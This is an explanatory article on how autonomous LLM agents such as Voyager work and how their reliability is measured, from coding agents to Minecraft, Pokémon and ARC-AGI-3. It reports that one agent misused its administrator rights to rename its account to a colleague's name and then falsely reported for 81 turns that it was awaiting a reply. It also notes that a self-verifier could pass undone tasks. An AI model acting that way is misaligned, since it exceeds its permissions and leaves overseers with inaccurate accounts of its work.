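# Voyager, Devin and other autonomous LLM agents: how they work and how their reliability is measured

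## What is an LLM-based agent, and what are its parts?

An LLM-based agent is a computer program that puts a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until it stops or is stopped. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on agents in engineering firms, defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Two of the best-known examples are Voyager, which played Minecraft in 2023 by writing its own small programs, and Devin, a commercial agent for software engineering that appeared in 2024.

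The loop distinguishes agents from other uses of the same models. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* contrasts agents with workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model fills in each one, whereas in an agent the model's own output determines which step comes next and how many steps there are. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run in loops, as *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out, but LLM agents are general-purpose. The same model can edit code, answer a customer or play a game.

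### From a prompt to a loop

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the model produces a marker that means "stop".

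The model usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to different text on different runs. It also keeps nothing between calls, so the prompt has to repeat whatever the model needs to know about earlier steps. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, says that capability comes from the model, while memory and reliability come from the loop around it.

A model can only write text, so it cannot open a file or run a command itself. The surrounding program gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting them, and carries out any request, or tool call, that appears in the model's output. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the program runs the tool, appends the tool's output to the previous prompt and sends it all back to the model (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

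### One cycle, step by step

The next example comes from software and uses four terms. A repository contains a software project's files and the history of changes to them. An issue is a written bug report or feature request. A unit test is a short program that runs one small piece of the code and checks whether the result is correct. A pull request is a proposed change to the repository, which someone reviews before merging it into the main version.

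Suppose an online shop delivers free on orders of £50 or more. A customer who spent exactly £50 had to pay £4 for delivery, and someone has opened an issue about it. A unit test now fails, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The first cycle might go like this:

1. The observation is the prompt: the developer's request, some standing instructions, the list of tools and the name of the current folder.
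2. The model writes a line or two of reasoning, to the effect that it should first find out how the test fails.
3. It then writes a tool call that asks to run the tests.
4. The program runs them and appends the result to the prompt: the test expected a charge of 0 and got 4.

That result is the observation for the second cycle, in which the model calls a tool to read the file that computes delivery charges. The file contains a condition that waives the charge when the total is *greater than* 50. In the third cycle, the model calls a tool to change this to *at least* 50. In the fourth, it runs the tests again, and they pass. The model then writes a message to the developer instead of another tool call, and the loop ends. The agent may also open a pull request so a person can review the change.

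The closing message is generated text, like everything before it. If the model had skipped the fourth cycle and written that the bug was fixed, the loop would have ended the same way. Designers can add checks, and Anthropic mentions a common one, a maximum number of cycles, but this limit does not check whether the work is correct.

### The scaffold and what it supplies

The program around the model is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. It supplies the prompts, tools, memory and loop. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for added tools and modules, but much of the literature treats the two words as synonyms.

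Small decisions in a scaffold can prevent whole classes of error. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software issues, the model kept getting file locations wrong after the agent moved to a different folder. The engineers changed the agent's file tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped.

Much of a scaffold's work is managing the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one call, including both input and output. Each cycle makes the prompt longer, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one task. When the prompt in Codex passes a set length, the scaffold replaces it with a much shorter version of the conversation so far, which Bolin calls compaction. The model can no longer see anything the shorter version leaves out unless the agent looks it up again.

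An agent's memory is therefore text that the scaffold stores and puts back into the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three kinds: the context window, a scratchpad for notes during the task, and a database that remains after the task ends. A coding agent might use the database to store a user's preferences, or a decision from last week that it would otherwise have to work out again.

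Most scaffolds also keep a trajectory, a record of every action, observation and message in one run. Almost everything researchers know about how agents fail comes from reading trajectories. Careful developers run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer or a restricted part of one, to keep its errors from reaching other systems. The isolation can have gaps. In Codex, for example, the sandbox covers the tool that runs commands, but tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

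Measurements of how much an agent's success depends on its scaffold appear to disagree. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) changed only the scaffold and found gaps of 0 to 8 percentage points, most of them small enough to be due to chance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports the smallest effect. Three recent models each attempted 642 tasks under three scaffolds, one of which provided only a command line. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

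That last experiment deserves the most weight because it is large and uses current models. However, all three of its scaffolds were general-purpose, so a company that tunes a scaffold to its own model may still gain a few points. The effect on cost is much clearer. Vats and Golev saw the number of tokens per solved task differ by a factor of up to 40 between scaffolds.

### Why early errors are costly

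An agent's wrong action can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer, because it changes the files, account or game world from which the agent's next action starts.

The simplest model of a long task is a chain in which every step must succeed. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, all t steps succeed with probability p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to show that the longest task an agent completes with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, while 99.9% accuracy raises that to 693 steps. Even a small error rate therefore makes a long task likely to fail, and a small improvement in accuracy lets an agent complete much longer tasks.

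Real agents break both assumptions behind the formula. First, their errors are not independent. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied programs that learn by copying an expert. If such a program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps, compared with Tε if the errors were independent. One mistake takes the program into situations the expert never met, where its training is of little help.

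Language models can also become less accurate when their earlier turns contain mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running sum as new words arrived, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but by the fifteenth turn even the best model in that test had made a mistake in more than half its runs. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell further, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did not show this effect. Many current agents use such models, so the problem is probably smaller now than it was in 2025.

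The other assumption, that one error ruins the run, is too pessimistic. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by coding agents that used models from 2025, and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. In the 1,184 failed runs, which lasted a median of 27 steps, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared only around step 16.

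In one of those runs, the agent tried to move into the folder that held the repository, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent carried on as if the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. No error message appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to save the result to the repository. Agents in failed runs got visible warnings about as often as agents in successful ones (72% against 74%), but the agent responded to a warning while there was still time in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones.

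Some errors have effects that remain after the run ends. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back. Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge 95 failed runs by teams of agents. It judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, but this figure is approximate because a model made the judgments.

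### ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT

The loop in its present form goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Earlier systems mostly either reasoned in text without acting or acted without writing out their reasoning. ReAct added written "thoughts" between the actions. A thought changes nothing in the environment, but it stays in the prompt, where it can hold a plan or record progress. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of tasks, against 45% for the best prompt with actions alone. Agents without thoughts tended to lose track of where things were.

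The thoughts themselves may not be responsible for ReAct's gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but less so to the loop, which has outlasted the original prompts. *SkVM* (2026) still describes agents such as Claude Code as working in a ReAct loop, although developers now train models directly to use tools.

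*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added lessons that carry over from one attempt to the next. After a failure, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the scaffold puts it in the prompt for the next attempt. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a typical failure was acting as if the agent held an object it had never picked up. With written lessons, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over a series of attempts. However, the household was reset to its starting state before each new attempt, which will not happen with a customer's database.

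AutoGPT users supplied only a goal, and the model broke it into subtasks and worked through them. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of a small games company, released it on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. It was free software released without experimental results, and Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's own description, calls it experimental.

### Open environments

An environment is whatever the agent acts on. An open environment, unlike chess, has no fixed list of legal moves and no single goal, and feedback may come long after the action that caused it. A command line is a good example because it accepts any program the agent can write, people use it for many purposes, and a mistake can stay hidden for many steps.

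Software became one of the two main testing grounds because much of the work is easy to check. An agent can run the code it has just written and correct it, which Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, sees as the great advance of coding agents. Researchers can also run tests to score the result. Reid and colleagues call software "the exception rather than the rule" and say that agents struggle in law because only a qualified practitioner can tell whether the work is good. A high score on coding tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent does work that cannot be checked automatically. Anthropic's guide notes that even in software, passing tests does not show that a change suits the wider system, so a person still has to review it.

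Games were the other testing ground. A researcher can restart a game as often as necessary, nobody loses money when the agent makes a mistake, and the game records what the player has found or made. Minecraft, in which players gather materials and build tools in a vast landscape, has all these advantages. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses it because it has no final goal or fixed story, so an agent has to find its own next task.

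## How does Voyager teach itself to play Minecraft, and how strong is the evidence?

Voyager plays Minecraft by writing small programs, running them in the game and keeping the ones that work. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA and four American universities released it in 2023 and built it on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4's weights do not change while Voyager plays. The agent stores what it learns as text, in a growing collection of programs and a list of the tasks it has completed or failed. The scaffold puts this text back into later prompts.

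A new player in Minecraft has no equipment. The player can use wood from a tree to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. A stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. This sequence of tools, known as the tech tree, gives researchers a simple way to measure progress.

Voyager has three parts. An automatic curriculum proposes a task, an iterative prompting loop writes a program for the task and revises it until it works, and a skill library stores the working program for later use.

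### Choosing a task

The automatic curriculum is a prompt that GPT-4 uses to choose the bot's next task. It opens with the goal, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and with rules that the task should be new, specific and not too hard for the bot's present tools and skills. It then describes the bot's situation, including its inventory and equipment, nearby blocks and creatures, the terrain, the time of day, and its health and hunger. It also lists completed and failed tasks to show the bot's progress. GPT-4 writes a few lines of reasoning and then a short task, such as mining a certain number of blocks or crafting a certain tool.

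The early prompts omit some of this information and list only basic inventory items, such as logs, planks and pickaxes. The full inventory appears after seven completed tasks, and health, hunger and time of day appear after fifteen. From then on, the prompt also includes background knowledge from GPT-3.5, an older model that cost a fifteenth as much as GPT-4. GPT-3.5 writes five to ten questions about the bot's situation, such as which ores occur in a sparse jungle, and answers them with or without a Minecraft wiki.

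Voyager receives the game as text and cannot see the screen, so its prompt forbids tasks whose results must be checked visually. This excludes placing, building, planting and trading.

### Writing and correcting the program

For each task, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function to control the bot. The function uses Mineflayer, a free programming interface for Minecraft bots, and commands that the researchers added, such as those to mine a named block or attack a named creature. Wang and colleagues chose programs over individual key presses because one program can hold a long sequence of actions and call other programs.

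The scaffold runs the function and collects three kinds of feedback for the next attempt. Environment feedback comes from messages in the game commands, such as one saying that the bot needs seven more iron ingots to make a chestplate. Execution errors come from the program itself. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", the program crashed because Minecraft has no such item, and the next version made a wooden axe instead. The third kind is self-verification. A second instance of GPT-4 receives the task and the bot's current state, decides whether the bot has succeeded and, if not, suggests what to do.

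GPT-4 then rewrites the function with all this feedback in its prompt. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager adds the task to the list of failures and gets a new one. The curriculum can propose the failed task again later.

### Storing it as a skill

When the verifier accepts a result, GPT-3.5 describes the program in at most six sentences. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The skill library stores the program under that embedding.

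To find useful skills for a new task, Voyager first has GPT-3.5 draft a general suggestion for how to do it. The scaffold computes an embedding for the suggestion together with the latest feedback from the game, finds the five stored programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings, and puts them in GPT-4's prompt. In a test on 309 samples, the right skill ranked first 80% of the time and was in the top five 96.5% of the time. New programs can call old ones, so a skill that smelts iron can use an earlier skill that builds the furnace.

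One of the paper's examples, crafting a stone shovel, shows how the parts work together. The curriculum proposes the task, and GPT-4 writes a program for it with five earlier skills in its prompt. The program fails, and the game's messages show that the bot needs two more sticks to make the shovel and two more planks to make the sticks. GPT-4's next version checks for sticks, then for planks, and cuts a log to make planks if there are too few. The verifier finds a stone shovel in the inventory and accepts the result. GPT-3.5 describes the program, the scaffold stores it, and the curriculum adds the task to its list of completed tasks and moves on.

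### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with versions of ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT that also used GPT-4. Each method had three runs of 160 iterations, where an iteration is one round of writing and running code. Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of 63. AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25, and neither ReAct nor Reflexion collected more than five in any run. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the others.

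The next table gives the average number of iterations before each method made its first tool of each kind, with the spread between runs and the number of runs that succeeded.

| Method | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Reflexion | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
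| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3 of 3) | 94 ± 72 (3 of 3) | 135 ± 103 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 9 ± 4 (3 of 3) | 29 ± 11 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 11 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 21 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

Another experiment tested whether the learned skills carry over to new tasks in a new world. The researchers emptied the bot's inventory, put it in a new world and asked it to obtain four items it had not been asked for earlier: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager completed each task in all three attempts, in about 19 iterations on average. ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT completed none within the 50-iteration limit. When the researchers gave AutoGPT Voyager's skill library, it succeeded in 4 of its 12 attempts.

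### How far the numbers can be trusted

The item counts are the strongest evidence that Voyager works. Its worst run produced 58 items and AutoGPT's best produced 25, so the gap is much larger than the variation between runs. The exact ratio is less certain, since Wang and colleagues lowered it from 3.3 in the original paper to 3.1 in the 2024 journal version.

The best-known claim, that Voyager climbs the tech tree up to 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, has much weaker support. The figure comes from dividing AutoGPT's 92 iterations for a wooden tool by Voyager's 6, and the 92 has a spread of 72. If that spread is a standard deviation, AutoGPT's three runs could have taken 20, 92 and 164 iterations, or about 50, 50 and 175. Either way, one slow run would account for much of the ratio. For iron tools, Voyager is 6.4 times faster. "Faster" here means fewer iterations, not less time or money,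 and each Voyager iteration includes an extra GPT-4 call for the verifier.

AutoGPT's figures are also inconsistent. The table reports that it made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs, but the list of items from its first run contains no tools. The 135 ± 103 for iron tools is also impossible if every run ended by iteration 160, because the spread could then be no more than about 43. Most likely, at least one AutoGPT run continued past the limit, in which case the tool table and the item counts cover different amounts of play. These problems don't cast doubt on Voyager's lead, but they are a good reason not to quote 15.3 as a measurement.

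The diamond result, one success in three runs, is very weak evidence of how often Voyager can make diamond tools. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 91%, and even three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of 29%. The result also depends on what the curriculum happened to propose, since nobody had told Voyager to make diamond tools. In the new world, where the researchers asked for a diamond pickaxe, Voyager made one every time.

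The comparison may also overstate Voyager's advantage. No LLM agent of the time could play Minecraft without modification, so Wang and colleagues adapted the other three. They told these agents to explore the world and get as many items as possible, a goal that Voyager's curriculum breaks into small tasks but that ReAct and Reflexion had to tackle whole. Wang and colleagues say those two did poorly because the goal was so abstract. Their version of AutoGPT did split the goal into subgoals, but it counted a subgoal as complete whenever the program ran without an error, even if the bot hadn't got the item. Specialists in AutoGPT might well have adapted it better.

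Mineflayer makes the game easier too. Voyager's mining command finds any named block within 32 blocks, walks the bot there and collects it, whereas a person has to recognise a tree on the screen, walk to it and hold down a button. The command does not check whether the block is in view, so it can find ore behind solid rock. If the bot dies, it comes back to life near the same place and keeps its inventory.

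Wang and colleagues explain that they made this choice because they wanted to study planning and learning with GPT-4, not vision or motor control, and because the version of GPT-4 available to them accepted only text. They also chose not to compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, because Voyager relies on Mineflayer's high-level commands and would be doing a different task. That seems reasonable, but the results show only that GPT-4 could plan and program its way through Minecraft, not whether it could play the game as people do. In a small demonstration, Voyager built a house and a portal with help from human volunteers, who described what was wrong with the half-built structures. *VoyagerVision* (2025) later added images to the design.

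### Which parts matter

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers removed or replaced one at a time and counted items again. The largest drop, 93%, came from replacing the curriculum with one that picked targets at random from 101 items Voyager had collected before. This is a very weak baseline, because a bot with no tools may have to make a diamond sword first, and it will use up its four rounds and fail.

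A curriculum written by a person also did worse than GPT-4's, but it had only ten tasks and led straight to a diamond, so it was a poor plan for collecting many different items. The experiment shows that the order of tasks matters a great deal, but not that GPT-4 orders them better than a knowledgeable player would.

Removing self-verification cut the number of items by 73%, more than removing either of the other kinds of feedback. Some of that loss may have come from wasted rounds. Without a verifier, the agent could not tell when a task was done, so it spent all four rounds on every task, even those it completed in the first, and 160 iterations were enough for only 40 tasks.

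Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its code as when GPT-3.5 did. A newer version of GPT-4 did about as well as the original.

The skill library made little difference early on. Without it, Voyager reached wooden and stone tools about as quickly, but its progress later levelled off. In the new world, Voyager without the library still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, taking about 30 iterations on average compared with 19 with the library, so the library mostly saved time.

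In the same experiment, GPT-4 divided each task into subgoals for both AutoGPT and Voyager, but AutoGPT had no verifier and failed every time. Reflexion had the verifier but no subgoals, and also failed every time. Only the agents with both succeeded regularly, so the rivals may have failed because they lacked this combination. The evidence is suggestive at best, because each agent had only three attempts per task and the same team had adapted the rivals, but it fits the 73% drop.

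### An agent that marks its own work

Voyager's curriculum generates tasks during play, so nobody can write a test for each one beforehand. Wang and colleagues used a second GPT-4 to check whether each task was completed, but they report that it sometimes makes mistakes. In one case, it failed to count the string dropped by a spider as evidence that the bot had killed it.

Two worked examples in the verifier's prompt suggest that it could also pass a task the bot has not done. One treats a full hunger bar as proof that the bot has eaten, and the other treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that it has killed a zombie. The verifier receives the bot's state after the program has run, but not before. A bot that was never hungry would therefore pass an eating task without eating, and one that had kept the flesh from an old fight could pass a new zombie task without fighting. Such errors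 do more harm than the spider mistake, which only wastes a few rounds and loses a good program, because they put bad programs in the library, where later programs may call them.

Even when the verifier is right, it has judged only one run of the program. One skill printed in the paper, for making wooden planks, has a bug that a single run can easily fail to expose. The program checks the inventory for a log and mines one if there is none. It doesn't check again after mining, so the variable that should hold the type of wood stays empty and the crafting step fails. The skill works when the bot already has a log, which was presumably the case when the verifier accepted it.

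GPT-4 also made mistakes in its other roles. The curriculum sometimes proposed making a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which was in the game at the time. The code sometimes used cobblestone as fuel, which does not burn in Minecraft, or called commands that the researchers had never written. Voyager can correct a bad command because the program crashes and the error goes into the next prompt. But no correction to the code can make a copper sword, so Voyager tries up to four times and then records the task as too hard.

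The headline results count items the bot actually collected, so the verifier's errors do not inflate them. The errors matter more to anyone who has only the agent's own list of completed tasks as a record of what it did. GPT-4 proposed those tasks, wrote the programs and judged the outcomes, so an error about how the game works could go undetected at all three stages.

Self-verification seems to work only when the model already has enough knowledge of the task to recognise success. *MindForge* (2024) reran Voyager's design with smaller, freely downloadable models and asked each agent to collect one block of dirt or wood, with 24 attempts per task. GPT-4 always succeeded. Mixtral-8x7B, the best of the small models, succeeded 27% of the time, and the other two 7% or less. One agent failed to collect dirt because its model wrongly treated a tool as necessary for digging, and the verifier, which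 ran on the same model, did not help it recover.

*MindForge* does not fully replicate the original results. Its tool figures for Voyager with GPT-4 match those in the original paper exactly, so they are probably copies. Independent tests are rare partly because they are expensive. In *Odyssey*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that running Voyager with GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars per experiment, and used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 instead. With GPT-4o-mini, Voyager equipped itself and beat a single zombie in all three runs, but it never managed to cook meat.

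Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which an agent with a library of 223 skills they had built in advance attempted each of five basic tasks 120 times. It obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 97%. Three runs would have left the success rate almost entirely uncertain. The result does not show that their agent is better than Voyager, which had to write its own skills and whose diamond test required a finished tool.

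### Skill libraries after Voyager

Voyager made the self-growing skill library a standard idea, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, treats Voyager as the prime example. Results outside Minecraft have been less encouraging.

A stored program only helps if a later task needs it. LEGO-Prover, which proves mathematical theorems, saves lemmas (small proved results) to use in later proofs. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examined its proofs and found that the lemmas were too specific and that LEGO-Prover did not reuse them in other problems. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) had already questioned whether LEGO-Prover and TroVE, which collects functions for solving word problems, reuse what they save. Several of Voyager's published skills look just as narrow. One smelts exactly five pieces of raw iron and another catches exactly five fish, although Voyager's prompt contains an instruction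 to make every function generic and reusable.

For current agents, a skill is usually a document of instructions, sometimes with code, that the scaffold adds to the prompt. On SkillsBench, a set of tasks for testing such documents, skills that models write for themselves barely help. *SoK* cites an average loss of 1.3 percentage points compared with using no skills, and an improvement in only one of five configurations. *SkillAxe* (2026) found a small gain on the same benchmark, from 46.7% to 49.4%. *SkillGenBench* (2026) found large differences between methods of generating skills, and found that reusable skills are particularly hard to write before the tasks are known.

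Finding the right skill is also harder outside Minecraft. Voyager searched a small library it had built for one game. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made agents search a large general collection. The benefit of having skills shrank as the settings got harder, and in the hardest one the agents did hardly better than agents with no skills.

*SoK* attributes the contrast to the checks available. Minecraft runs each program and returns a definite result, but many office and software tasks have no such test. A skill library that grows without one accumulates "skill debt", faulty or useless entries that someone will later have to remove. Results from revising skills support this explanation. *SkillAxe* evaluated each model-written skill on its task and rewrote it once, which closed 47% to 67% of the gap between those skills and human-written ones. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills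 Work in the Wild*, retrieving and refining skills together raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 57.7% to 65.5%.

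## What have game-playing agents shown since Voyager?

Voyager received a text description of the Minecraft world and moved its character with ready-made commands. Some agents in 2026 need neither. Claude Fable 5 finished a full-length Pokémon game from screenshots alone, and GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person. It is often hard to tell how much the model contributed to such results, because a scaffold can supply a map, a memory or most of the strategy.

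### The Pokémon runs

*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* are two versions of the same 1990s game, in which the player walks through towns and mazes, trains a team of creatures and fights a series of opponents, ending with the Champion. According to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI's intelligence*, David Hershey of Anthropic launched a public stream of Claude's attempts at the game in February 2025, which inspired similar streams with models from OpenAI and Google.

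Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model on the Pokémon stream, wrote a paragraph of reasoning, pressed one button, looked at the result and repeated the process. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes it getting stuck in Viridian Forest, a maze, sometimes for days. After more than a month and several runs, it had not finished the game. It struggled partly because it had trouble seeing what was happening. The scaffold laid extra information over the picture to help it read the pixel art, but the model saw nothing between frames and could not tell when its character had bumped into a tree, as Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* later explained.

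Gemini had much more help with *Pokémon Blue*. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of the scaffold, which an independent developer built. The scaffold read facts about the game from the console's memory and gave them to Gemini along with a screenshot. Gemini's past actions stayed in the prompt until the scaffold replaced them with a summary, which it did every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same prompt and criticised the first one's play. Gemini could also call on two more instances of itself, one prompted to find routes and the other to solve boulder-pushing puzzles. Gemini finished the game, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, praised the win on stage in 2025.

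We cannot tell from these two runs which model played better, because their scaffolds were so different. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on a range of video games, offers a fairer comparison from the same period. On *Pokémon Red*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 in all three trials, and Claude 3.7 averaged 63.9, a smaller gap than the streams might suggest. Both models could play from a text description of the game, and adding screenshots made no difference for Gemini.

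A scaffold can do so much that the model hardly matters. In September 2026, a system called Jev finished *Pokémon Red* in under a week. Jev picks one option from a list. It is not a language model and cannot read the screen or write text. According to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, the developer, Andrew Boyd, had Claude Opus 5 watch the game log and change the options, or their wording, whenever Jev got stuck. The log of changes to the scaffold grew to 474 entries. Another developer, Christian Mathiesen, first let Jev choose the buttons itself, and it never left the starting town.

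According to Anthropic, Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, with no maps, navigation aids or information from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with such tools. As recently as January 2026, the public stream, then running Claude Opus 4.5, had still not finished *Red*.

However, one completed run cannot show how often the model would succeed, and the model has read about Pokémon. qingze, a blogger who repeated the vision-only set-up, noticed that Fable 5 had written down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game showed it. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze attributes half of the model's fluency to memorised walkthroughs. That share is a guess, but the early mention of the parcel is good evidence that the model wasn't working everything out from the screen.

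### SIMA 2

Google DeepMind relied more on training. Its agent SIMA 2, described in Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues' *SIMA 2* (2025), plays many three-dimensional games. It takes in the screen image, acts through a keyboard and mouse as a person does, and follows instructions such as "find some wood". The team trained a Gemini model further on gameplay so that the model itself turns images into key presses. Its memory is short because a long prompt would make it too slow for a game that continues while it chooses an action.

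SIMA 2 can also practise without human demonstrations. Gemini proposes tasks in a new game and scores the attempts, and the team then trains SIMA 2 on the results. GPT-4 did both jobs in Voyager, but Voyager stored what it learned as programs that anyone could read and check for bugs. SIMA 2 stores what it learns in its weights, where an error would be much harder to find.

### A benchmark of unfamiliar games

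ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, prevents models from relying on walkthroughs. It has 135 small puzzle games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover what its actions do and how to win. Each new level combines the rules in a harder way. Twenty-five of the games are public, 55 are for official tests and 55 are for a competition. People with no training or instructions solved all the games.

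The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's own paper, reasons that this number covers both the exploration needed to learn a game and the moves needed to win it. If a human baseline takes h actions on a level and the agent takes a, the level score s is (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15. *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent for these games, gives the formula for a game with L levels of which the agent completes the first k:

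score = (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + k·sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

Later levels therefore count for more. The score is capped at what the agent would get for completing the same levels at the human pace. An agent that completes the first four levels of a five-level game at that pace scores 10/15, or 67%. If it takes twice as many actions as a human on every level, each level is worth a quarter as much, and it scores 17%. A low score can mean that the agent got stuck or that it used many more actions than a human would.

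When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Nine months later, the best official scores are close to 100%, but only with one of two scaffolds.

### The same model with and without aids

ARC Prize's standard scaffold is the same for every company's models. It carries forward only the notes the model writes, so the rest of the model's reasoning is lost before the next action. The second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, uses features a company offers with its model. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The adapter contains no maps or knowledge of the games.

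The next table compares the two. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI measured Sol's higher score itself, with the same two features switched on. The other scores are the latest, from December 2026, and come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

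| Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Changing the scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, and the higher-scoring run was also cheaper, at $18,817 instead of $26,098. With the adapter, the model scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including one from her own outlet, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models ran under different scaffolds.

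She is right about the comparison, but her headline overstates the result. Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of help. Switching from Sol to Astra added about 55 points under the standard scaffold and 62 under the other, more than either model gained from the change of scaffold. The two effects also depend on each other, so nobody can divide the 99.9% between the model and the scaffold.

This seems to conflict with the large coding experiment, in which the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance. The difference is probably due to memory. A coding agent can reread the files it has changed, so much of its progress is saved in the repository. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, most of the progress is what the agent has learned about the rules, and the standard scaffold discards that unless the model writes it down. The scaffolds in the coding experiment presumably did not discard so much.

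Not everyone accepts that the adapter is fair. ARC Prize originally held that a truly general system should not need outside help. François Chollet, its co-founder, now accepts general features that any customer can use, as long as the settings and costs are public. He rejects scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

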